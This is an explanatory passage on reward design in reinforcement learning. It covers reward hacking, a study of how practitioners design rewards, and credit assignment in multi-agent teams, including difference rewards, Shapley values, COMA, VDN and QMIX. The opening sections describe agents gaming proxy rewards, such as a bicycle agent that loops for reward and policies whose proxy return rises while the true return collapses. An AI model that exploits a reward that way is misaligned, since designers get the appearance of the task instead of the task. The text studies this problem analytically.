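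Better algorithms can thus make rewards for progress unnecessary, but they don't fix a faulty reward. DeepMind (2020) attributes such failures to the way people specify the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The bicycle agent had found a loophole that earned it the reward it was offered, and a stronger algorithm might have found it sooner.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Designers often train an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can go wrong. Write J₁(π) for the return expected from policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its return under the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′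 such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy return and lower the true one. The definition applies whether or not a learning algorithm would ever make that switch.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable rewards with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. This makes the proxy hackable with respect to the owner's reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower for the owner than another choice.

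A proxy that ignores small differences can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. A proxy of 1 per room works if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy again leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. One that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both. Switching from the first robot's behavior to the second's raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable.

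This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. On the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return would be useless for learning.

The proof rests on the fact that an expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

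F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. These values make each policy a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return. The theorem requires only that the set of policies has room for a small step in every direction the environment allows. If two reward functions have different directions, some such step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The policies at the two ends of that step make the pair of reward functions hackable.

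Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some margin of the best. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an ε-greedy agent. The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is useful for learning and ranks the policies differently. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually turn the true reward into a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. With finitely many policies, there is a first point at which two of them tie, and the reward at that point is still unhackable.

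Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair of proxy and true rewards is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even if no agent would ever come across them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and others, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some of those cases, both returns rose at first, and then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so a designer who stopped checking early would have missed the collapse.

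*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022. Small losses on the way to a good policy don't count as reward hacking, but driving worse than the people the agent was meant to replace would. However, someone has to choose the base policy, and whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on that choice.

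### How practitioners choose rewards

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error, without proving anything about them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The team then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design rewards by trial and error. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates.

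The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, and the agent has to go to the water to drink.

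Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Everyone could use the task reward, which is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added other rewards, and they tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each.

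Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each final reward function and checked whether it did as well at avoiding hunger as the best policy under the task reward. When food and water were close together, 83% of the reward functions passed. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so more than half of the participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task.

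One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but when the food is far away, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, for a reward of 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent makes the trip without getting thirsty on the way. It gets 0.3 on each of those nine steps, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before it becomes thirsty, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, which is less than the 0.3 for staying at the water. With the food three steps away, the trip gives about 0.5 per step and is the better choice, so a test with the food that close would not reveal the mistake.

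The participant had ranked the four situations from best to worst, as 83% of the group did. But an agent adds up rewards over time, and it can repeatedly collect a modest reward in a situation the designer meant only as an intermediate step. Only 30% of participants mentioned this accumulation.

A second fault, harder to see, was that a reward function can suit one algorithm so closely that it works badly with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and chosen one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With an algorithm called DDQN, for example, the agent spent 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes using one participant's earlier reward function, but 1,031 using the one they submitted.

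To measure the effect on a larger scale, the team trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. This makes comparisons between algorithms doubtful. If researchers tune a reward function while developing one algorithm and then test another algorithm on it, the second may do worse because the reward function was tuned for the first.

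The study covers one small game, and most of the participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. But the people who made these mistakes knew how the algorithms worked, and the reward they were writing had only four numbers. A reward for several agents has more numbers, and it raises problems that even the best single-agent reward doesn't solve.

### Learning while the others learn

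In the hallway, the value of going left changes as the other robot learns, so the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan does not apply. The same is true of any game with a single state, because the true value of agent i's action is an average over what the others do:

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) × Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is the probability that the others choose the combination of actions a₋ᵢ. In larger games, the chance of reaching each next state is an average of the same kind, so it shifts too.

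The theorem's conditions can even make it harder to keep up with other agents. With learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a Q-value is the average of all the rewards so far. Suppose one robot in the hallway goes left half the time during the other's first hundred tries of "left", and always goes left after that. After another hundred tries, the second robot's estimate for "left" is about 7.5, although the true value is now 10. With a constant learning rate, the old rewards would lose their influence much faster, but the estimates would never settle when rewards are random.

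Joint-action learners have a similar difficulty because they count their partners' past choices. Claus and Boutilier found that an agent with a long record of its partner's behaviour needs a lot of contrary evidence before it responds to a change. They had some success in early trials with counting only recent choices.

When agents compete, their strategies may never stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first agent, and so on. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) review such cases in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* If both players respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves, those frequencies converge to an equilibrium in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not always in other games. They judge that extensions of Q-learning have done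 well in purely competitive and purely cooperative games, and less well in games that mix the two.

### Who earned the team's reward?

If every agent receives the team's total reward, they all share the same goal, but each agent's own contribution is hard to detect. Suppose a team of ten robots is rewarded in each round by the number of parcels it delivers. One robot can either work, which adds one parcel, or idle. Each of the other nine independently delivers a parcel with probability 0.5. Their combined total has a standard deviation of 1.5 parcels per round, which is larger than the one parcel the first robot adds by working.

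To see the difference reliably, the robot has to average over many rounds. For the gap between its two averages to be at least twice the standard error, it needs about 18 rounds of working and 18 of idling. In a team of a hundred, it needs about 198 of each. The number grows in proportion to the size of the team, even if the others keep behaving the same way while the robot experiments. A difference reward removes most of this noise by subtracting the score the team would have had without the robot.

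### A good action that looks bad

In the game with a penalty of −100, two agents with identical rewards went directly to a poor equilibrium. In the climbing game, another of Claus and Boutilier's examples, they also reach a poor equilibrium, but less directly. Agent A chooses a0, a1 or a2, agent B chooses b0, b1 or b2, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell. The last row and column give each action's average reward when the other agent chooses at random.

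| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, which gives a reward of 11. But against a partner that is still exploring at random, a0 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, while a2 averages (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7. A therefore prefers a2. B likewise prefers b2, so the two agents begin by playing a2 and b2 for a reward of 5.

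They don't stay there. While A keeps playing a2, B learns that b1 gives a reward of 6 and switches to it. A then learns that a1 gives 7 against b1 and switches too. In Claus and Boutilier's runs of 2,500 rounds, the agents followed this path and stopped at a1 with b1. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, because any change by one agent alone lowers the reward.

To reach 11 from there, both agents would have to switch together. If A tries a0 alone, it receives −30. If B divides its choices between b0 and b1, a0 is A's best action only when B plays b0 more than 36/47 of the time (about 77%). B has no reason to do that, since playing b0 against a1 also gives it −30.

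Claus and Boutilier argue informally that both independent and joint-action learners will almost surely reach some equilibrium in such games if each agent tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates meet the usual conditions and its exploration fades to zero. Shoham and colleagues call this a conjecture. As exploration fades, each step towards equilibrium can take longer than the one before.

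A joint-action learner can do better, because its table records a reward of 11 for a0 with b0. Claus and Boutilier tried a rule that scores each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. In the climbing game, a0 would score 11. They tested the rule on the earlier three-action game, with a penalty of −10, and it did badly. That game has two joint actions with a reward of 10, and an agent that ignores its partner's habits can't tell which to aim for.

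Two other rules reached one of the best equilibria every time. One multiplied the best possible reward by the probability that the partner would make the matching choice, and the other averaged the best possible reward with the ordinary expected value. The averaging rule lost less reward while learning. Independent learners can't use either rule, because they don't observe what their partners do.

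### Robots that got in each other's way

Rewarding each agent for its own results makes it much clearer which agent's actions earned the reward, but it can also set the agents against each other. A robot rewarded for each parcel it carries home gains nothing by letting another robot through a doorway first. This can lead to a social dilemma, in which every agent does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

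Maja Matarić's experiments in the 1990s were among the first to face these problems with real robots. In 1994, she had four mobile robots learn to search for pucks and bring them home. The robots chose among four ready-made behaviours (wandering, spreading out, heading home and resting) instead of motor commands. Each robot used four yes-or-no conditions in place of raw sensor readings: whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close and whether it was time to rest. These conditions give 16 situations, so with four behaviours a robot had only 64 values to learn.

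A reward for delivering a puck was still too rare, because noisy sensors and other robots often interrupted the trip. Matarić added two kinds of reward. The first was given for events, and was positive when a robot picked up a puck and negative when it dropped one away from home. The second, which she called progress estimators, rewarded a robot for carrying a puck closer to home or moving away from another robot in its way, and penalised it for doing the opposite. Because of the penalty, a robot could not gain reward by repeatedly advancing and retreating, as the bicycle did.

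She compared three versions by how much of the correct policy the robots learned. Q-learning with a single reward for delivery did worst, rewards for events did better, and rewards for events combined with progress estimators did best. The result supports hand-designed rewards, but the designer already knew the correct policy, so it doesn't show that they would help a designer who didn't.

Matarić also studied behaviour that helps the group but disadvantages the robot that performs it. In work she published in 1997, four robots learned social rules, such as when to give way, and two others learned a task that needed close coordination. A robot that gives way loses time and gets none of the benefit, so its own reward discourages it from following the rule. Matarić had the robots broadcast what they sensed and the rewards they received to their neighbours, so that a robot could learn from how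 its actions affected others.

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of robots by Q-learning with one of three kinds of reward: a reward for each robot's own performance, a reward for the whole team's performance, or shaped rewards in the style of Matarić's. He wanted to measure how the choice of reward affects whether the robots come to behave alike or take on different roles. A designer who needs specialists may therefore want a different reward from one who needs interchangeable robots.

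### What should the agents be learning to do?

Researchers have often judged multi-agent learning by whether it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues object that this goal lacks a clear justification. They illustrate the problem with a game in which one player chooses the row and the other the column. The first number in each cell is the row player's reward.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
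| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player 1 more than Up, whatever the column player does. An independent learner will therefore settle on Down, the column player will learn to respond with Left, and the row player will receive 2 per round. If the row player keeps choosing Up instead, the column player will learn to respond with Right, and the row player will receive 3 per round. By accepting a lower reward at first, the row player teaches the column player a response that is better for both. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching can't be separated when several agents adapt to each other.

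Their second example is rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against anyone, but won't win a tournament, because the winners exploit their opponents' habits.

Shoham and colleagues find five aims in the literature, often mixed together. Some researchers use learning to compute equilibria, some want to describe how people or animals learn, and some ask which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. The other two aims are to design a whole team that performs well and to design a single agent that earns a high reward among agents that somebody else controls.

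For that single agent, they propose a test with three parts. The agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, never do much worse than it could guarantee itself against anyone, and perform well against copies of itself. They prefer this to a popular alternative, which requires that an agent never regret not having played one fixed action throughout. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, that standard leads to constant betrayal because it takes the opponent's moves as given and so ignores the chance to encourage cooperation.

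Economists and computer scientists wrote several replies to the article. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, argue that only some of the five aims matter for economics. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, defend the descriptive aim with evidence that surprisingly simple models, in which people don't look ahead, can predict human learning in some settings with several participants.

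Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thinks the framework is too narrow. His example is simulated robot soccer, where each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must decide what to do ten times a second with incomplete information. Soccer is formally a stochastic game, but Stone sees little hope of finding an equilibrium in it. In his own work, he chose specific skills for the players to learn, such as how and where to pass. He also defends single-agent methods as a useful first attempt, since an algorithm may work even where its guarantees don't hold.

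The disagreement matters less to someone who designs a whole team. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium analysis rarely has a role there, because the agents cannot depart from the algorithm they are given. The designer instead judges the team by the value of the joint policy and how hard it is to learn. By that standard, the agents in the climbing game fail when they settle for 7, even though neither could do better by changing only its own action.

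## How can a team's shared reward be divided among its members?

The simplest way to reward a team with a shared goal is to give every agent the team's score. But the other agents' actions then add noise to each agent's reward. In the parcel example, the number of rounds a robot needed to detect that its own work helped grew in proportion to the size of the team.

A better learning algorithm can't remove this problem entirely, as Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. In their worst case, each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learner sees only the team's average. To get within 0.05 of the best average, it needs at least

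(0.32n − 1.4) / ln(n + 1)

trials. The proof counts possibilities. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the learner can end up with at most that many different policies. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the right actions, and any one policy is nearly optimal for only a tiny share of them. With few trials, there are too few possible policies to cover all the cases.

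For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days, and Bagnell and Ng think the real figure could be on the order of 100,000 days. If each agent could see its own reward, one trial would be enough in this game, because a reward of 0 means the other action is right. Bagnell and Ng show that in larger problems the number of trials can grow with only the logarithm of n, if each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the agents explore well.

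### Paying each agent for what it adds

Many teams have no ready-made individual rewards, so someone has to derive them from the team's score. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed paying each agent the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had without that agent. Write W(z) for the score when the agents take the joint action z, and z₋ᵢ for the same joint action with agent i left out. Agent i's reward is

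Dᵢ(z) = W(z) − W(z₋ᵢ)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses the name "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

Suppose three agents each choose one of three sites, and the team's score is the number of distinct sites they cover. Two agents are at site 1 and one is at site 2, so the score is 2. If either agent at site 1 were removed, the other would still cover the site, so each of them has a difference reward of 0. Without the agent at site 2, the score would fall to 1, so that agent's difference reward is 1. If one of the agents at site 1 moves to site 3, the score rises to 3 and that agent's difference reward rises to 1.

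The two increases match because the difference reward is aligned with the team's score: whenever an agent raises its own reward by changing its action, the score rises too. (Wolpert and Tumer call this property factoredness.) The proof takes two lines. If only agent i changes its action, turning z into z′, then z′₋ᵢ = z₋ᵢ, because the other agents' actions are the same. The subtracted terms therefore cancel, leaving

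Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = W(z′) − W(z)

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the same proof works if the designer subtracts any other quantity that does not depend on agent i's action. If the designer subtracts nothing, each agent's reward is the team's score, which is perfectly aligned but noisy.

The choice of what to subtract affects a second desirable property, learnability, which is high when an agent's reward depends mainly on its own action. With the parcels, the difference reward is 1 for working and 0 for idling, whatever the other robots do, so one try of each is enough to learn which is better in a team of any size. Some noise remains in the game with three sites, because when one agent leaves site 1, the reward of the agent that stays also rises from 0 to 1, although its own action did not change.

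Alignment is guaranteed only when one agent changes its action at a time. If both agents leave site 1 for site 3, each expecting to add a site, the score stays at 2. The difference reward also has the same Nash equilibria as the team's score, so it doesn't remove the poor equilibrium worth 7 in the climbing game. It also doesn't make the best action in that game look any better to an agent whose partner explores at random. The amount subtracted from A's reward depends only on B's action, so it shifts the averages for A's three actions equally, and a2 still has the highest average.

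### Air traffic and a crowded beach

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested the difference reward in FACET, a NASA simulator of US air traffic. Each agent controlled a "fix", a point on the map that flight plans pass through, and chose how many miles apart the approaching aircraft had to fly. A larger gap reduces congestion further along the route but delays the aircraft behind. The team's score penalized both delays and sectors that held more aircraft than their official capacity. In one test, 20 agents used a simple form of Q-learning to manage 300 aircraft and two congested areas.

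Computing the difference rewards exactly took 21 simulator runs per learning step, one with the full team and one with each of the 20 agents removed. Tumer and Agogino therefore also tried an estimate that required no runs beyond the one with the full team. The simulator was needed only to count the aircraft in each sector, and the penalties were quick to compute from those counts. Each agent recorded the average counts that followed each of its own actions. To estimate the score without its influence, the agent subtracted the average for the action it had taken from the actual counts, added the overall average and recomputed the penalties.

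| Method | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | none | −639.0 |
| Team's score as reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |

With the same number of simulator runs, the estimated difference reward gave a total penalty 44% smaller than the team's score did. The exact difference reward did slightly better but needed 21 times as many runs. The comparison gave similar results with 50 agents. The estimate did not help early in learning, when the agents had few counts to average. Agogino and Tumer, in *A Multiagent Approach to Managing Air Traffic Flow*, later reported up to 80% less congestion than with a shared reward.

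The method needs to score how the team would have done without one of its agents. A simulator can provide this score, but a real team of robots can't repeat the same task with one robot missing. In a long task, removing a robot would also change what happens afterwards. The aircraft estimate avoided this simulation because a single agent usually controlled each aircraft, so the agents' effects on the counts could roughly be added together. Designers can't assume this in tasks where agents have to act together.

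A simpler reward, based only on what happens near the agent, can be badly aligned with the team's score. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) has 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x agents is worth x × e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven agents, and the team's score is the sum over the five sections. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a score of about 10.3. If each agent instead receives the value of its own section, the agents have a reason to spread out evenly, twenty to a section, and the score is only 5.7. Each agent then earns 1.15, but its difference reward would be −0.11 because its presence lowers the team's score.

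In the experiments, agents did poorly when rewarded for the value of their own section, significantly better when rewarded with the team's score, and significantly better again with the difference reward. Devlin and colleagues also combined difference rewards with potential functions, which helped agents learn faster.

A designer can also check a reward's alignment and learnability before training. Agogino and Tumer found that this check identified good rewards for simulated teams of rovers about a hundred times faster than running full simulations (*Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*).

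### Shares that add up to the score

Difference rewards don't really divide the score. In the first arrangement of the three agents they add up to 1, while the score is 2, because neither agent at site 1 gets any credit for covering it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, shares out the whole score. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and that each is credited with the amount by which the score rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

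φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [W(C ∪ {i}) − W(C)]

The sum runs over every group C of agents that doesn't include i, and |C| is the number of agents in the group. The first bracket is the probability that exactly this group has joined before i.

The agent at site 2 always adds 1, so its Shapley value is 1. Each agent at site 1 adds 1 if it joins before the other and 0 if it joins after, so each gets 1/2. The three values add up to the score of 2. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that always shares out the whole score, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and, when two scores are added together, gives each agent the sum of its shares of the two.

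Those are good properties for sharing out a payment, but the Shapley value isn't always aligned with the team's score. Suppose site 1 is worth 10, site 2 is worth 4, and two agents are both at site 1. The score is 10 and each agent's Shapley value is 5. If one agent moves to site 2, the score rises to 14 but that agent's Shapley value falls to 4, so agents trained on their Shapley values would have a reason to stay where they are. By contrast, the moving agent's difference reward rises from 0 to 4. Training rewards don't have to add up to any particular total, so a designer who wants the highest score has little reason to give up alignment for a fair division.

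The other drawback is the amount of computation. The formula needs the score of every possible group, and n agents can form 2ⁿ groups, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. The 20 air-traffic agents can form about a million, so a single learning step would take twelve days of computing if each simulator run takes one second. Sampling random orders makes the calculation practical. If an agent adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, a hundred sampled orders estimate its value with a standard error of 0.05. SHARP, a recent method for training teams of language-model agents, uses Shapley values to assign credit.

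### COMA's learned baseline

Foerster and colleagues replaced the simulator with a neural network in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which introduced a method called COMA. Each agent has a policy network that gives a probability for each of its actions. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the return from the state and the actions of all the agents. Because only training uses the critic, the agents can later act on their own observations. After each joint action, training goes through four steps for each agent i:

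1. The critic estimates the Q-value of the joint action the agents took.
2. It also estimates the Q-value for every other action agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.
3. The average of all these estimates, weighted by the probabilities in agent i's policy, is the baseline.
4. If the estimate from step 1 is above the baseline, training makes agent i's action more likely. If it is below, training makes the action less likely.

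The difference between the estimate and the baseline is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

If the policy of one of the two agents at site 1 still gives each site a probability of 1/3, its baseline is the average score over its three choices. With the other two agents fixed at sites 1 and 2, the score would be 2 if it chose site 1 or 2 and 3 if it chose site 3, so the baseline is 7/3. Staying at site 1 has an advantage of −1/3, and moving to site 3 has an advantage of 2/3. The gap between the two is 1, as it is with the difference reward.

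*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea of comparing an agent's contribution with a counterfactual back to difference rewards. An even closer forerunner is the "Aristocrat utility" in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, which compares the action an agent took with its average action.

The baseline doesn't bias learning, because it is the same whichever action agent i takes. The average update multiplies the baseline b by the sum of πᵢ × ∇ log πᵢ over the agent's actions, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. That sum equals ∇ Σ πᵢ, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that a single critic can serve all the agents.

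In battles from the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit, COMA learned faster than other methods with policy networks and critics, and performed significantly better in the end. Its best runs were competitive with the best systems that controlled all the units centrally. But the credit COMA assigns to each agent is only as accurate as its critic, and its developers warned that critics of this kind become harder to train as teams grow.

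### Splitting the Q-value

Value factorisation avoids counterfactuals altogether. Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), in 2017. Each agent has its own network, which gives a value for each of its actions based on what that agent has observed. The team's Q-value is the sum:

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training applies the Q-learning update to this sum, using the team's reward, and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error, so the agents don't need individual rewards. Each agent's network learns high values for actions that tend to go with a high reward for the team. Each agent then takes its own highest-valued action, and together these actions have the highest possible sum. Ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 values in total, rather than every combination of actions.

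VDN can be exact only if the team's value is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, which isn't true in the climbing game. If both agents explore at random, the best-fitting sum values a0 with b0 at −9.2, although the true reward is 11, and a2 with b2 at 8.8, although the true reward is 5. VDN would therefore start with the same poor choice as independent learners.

Tabish Rashid and colleagues at Oxford relaxed the condition in 2018 with QMIX. A mixing network combines the agents' values into the team's Q-value, and the mixture can be different in each state. The only condition is that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's Q-value:

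∂Q(team) / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX allows no negative weights in its mixing network, so an increase in one agent's value can't reduce the team's total value. Each agent can therefore still choose its own highest-valued action.

Three games for two agents show what each condition rules out. In the first, each robot that works delivers one parcel. In the second, a heavy box moves only if both robots push. In the third, the robots choose between two sites and score one point for each site they cover.

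| Game | Both take action 1 | One takes each action | Both take action 2 | VDN exact? | QMIX exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels (1 = idle, 2 = work) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy box (1 = wait, 2 = push) | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Two sites | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | No |

QMIX can represent the heavy box task because pushing is never worse than waiting, whatever the other robot does. In the game with two sites, each robot should choose the site the other doesn't, and QMIX can't represent this because it gives each robot one value per site, which can't depend on the other robot's simultaneous choice. If a robot's value for site 1 is at least as high as its value for site 2, the team's Q-value must also be at least as high when that robot chooses site 1, even if the other robot chooses site 1 too.

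The robots may still coordinate. Once each robot usually goes to its own site, QMIX can fit the score of 2 for that arrangement and the score of 1 when either robot changes site alone. Its estimate is then wrong only when both robots swap sites, which rarely happens. The restriction does more harm in games like the climbing game, where the agents are heavily penalized if only one of them attempts its part of a good joint action.

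In the first tests of each method, VDN did better than independent learners in small two-agent games, and the newer QMIX did better than VDN in StarCraft II battles.

### How the methods rank now

Recent comparisons don't support that order. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven algorithms, including QMIX and COMA but not VDN, on a wide range of purely cooperative tasks. COMA was among the worst overall, and QMIX was mediocre. The most consistent algorithms were MAPPO, MAA2C, QPLEX (a successor to QMIX that removes QMIX's restriction) and CDS, which builds on QPLEX. MAPPO and MAA2C use a critic that receives more information than any single agent, but they don't separate the agents' contributions.

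The gap was widest in some of the larger teams. In one task, eight agents had to gather around food on a 25 × 25 grid and collect it together. MAA2C scored 0.52 and MAPPO 0.41, while COMA scored 0.03 and QMIX 0.02. But QMIX did very well in some games played from screen images. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used standard settings with little tuning, so some of the algorithms could probably do better.

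COMA does much better in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of tasks in which the agents' interests partly conflict. In one group of these tasks, it scored about 804,000, against 667,000 for VDN, 608,000 for QMIX and 89,000 for MAPPO. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because these aren't pure team tasks, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the tasks.

The choice of algorithm can also make little difference to the score. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, studied teams of three to nine agents that divide up tasks scattered over a map, much like the agents choosing sites. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. Cardei and colleagues compared algorithms in pairs, including VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and independent learners, on nine versions of the problem. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two scores were within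 1% of each other, but in 31 of those 121, one algorithm's agents picked the same task at least twice as often as the other's.

Adding a penalty for such clashes reduced their rate by 11.7% with QMIX and 3.8% with independent Q-learners, while the task score changed by less than 0.4%. A clash wastes only one turn here, so even a method that prevented all clashes might barely improve the score.

In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) used tasks where failing to cooperate has much worse consequences. Agents cross a grid to reach exits, and lasers kill any agent of a different colour. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour to let the others pass, but earns nothing directly for doing so. The reward is 1 for each agent that gets out, another 1 if all of them do, and −1 for a death. Molinghen and colleagues generated layouts and proved that the whole team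 could not escape them in the time allowed unless an agent blocked a laser for others.

In all five sets of layouts with three agents, VDN got the most agents out, averaging 16.1%, and QMIX got the fewest, averaging 6.9%. MAPPO came fourth of five, at 10.5%. In a smaller test with two agents, MAPPO came first at 43.6%, ahead of VDN at 22.7% and QMIX at 19.3%.

Neither order is good evidence about cooperation, because in nearly all the successes, agents left on their own. After a million training steps, all three agents got out in only 10 of 375,000 test episodes. In the two-agent test, no algorithm got both agents out more than 0.4% of the time when they had to cooperate, but MAPPO got both out 79% of the time when they didn't. The agents almost never received the reward for a joint success, so there was hardly any of it to divide. Molinghen and colleagues couldn't determine whether the main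 obstacle was too little training, poor exploration or poor credit assignment.

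## How can rewards be designed when the agents' interests conflict?

A team's reward can be divided among its members only if they share a score. Agents that work for different owners have no shared score, and one may be able to gain at another's expense. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0.

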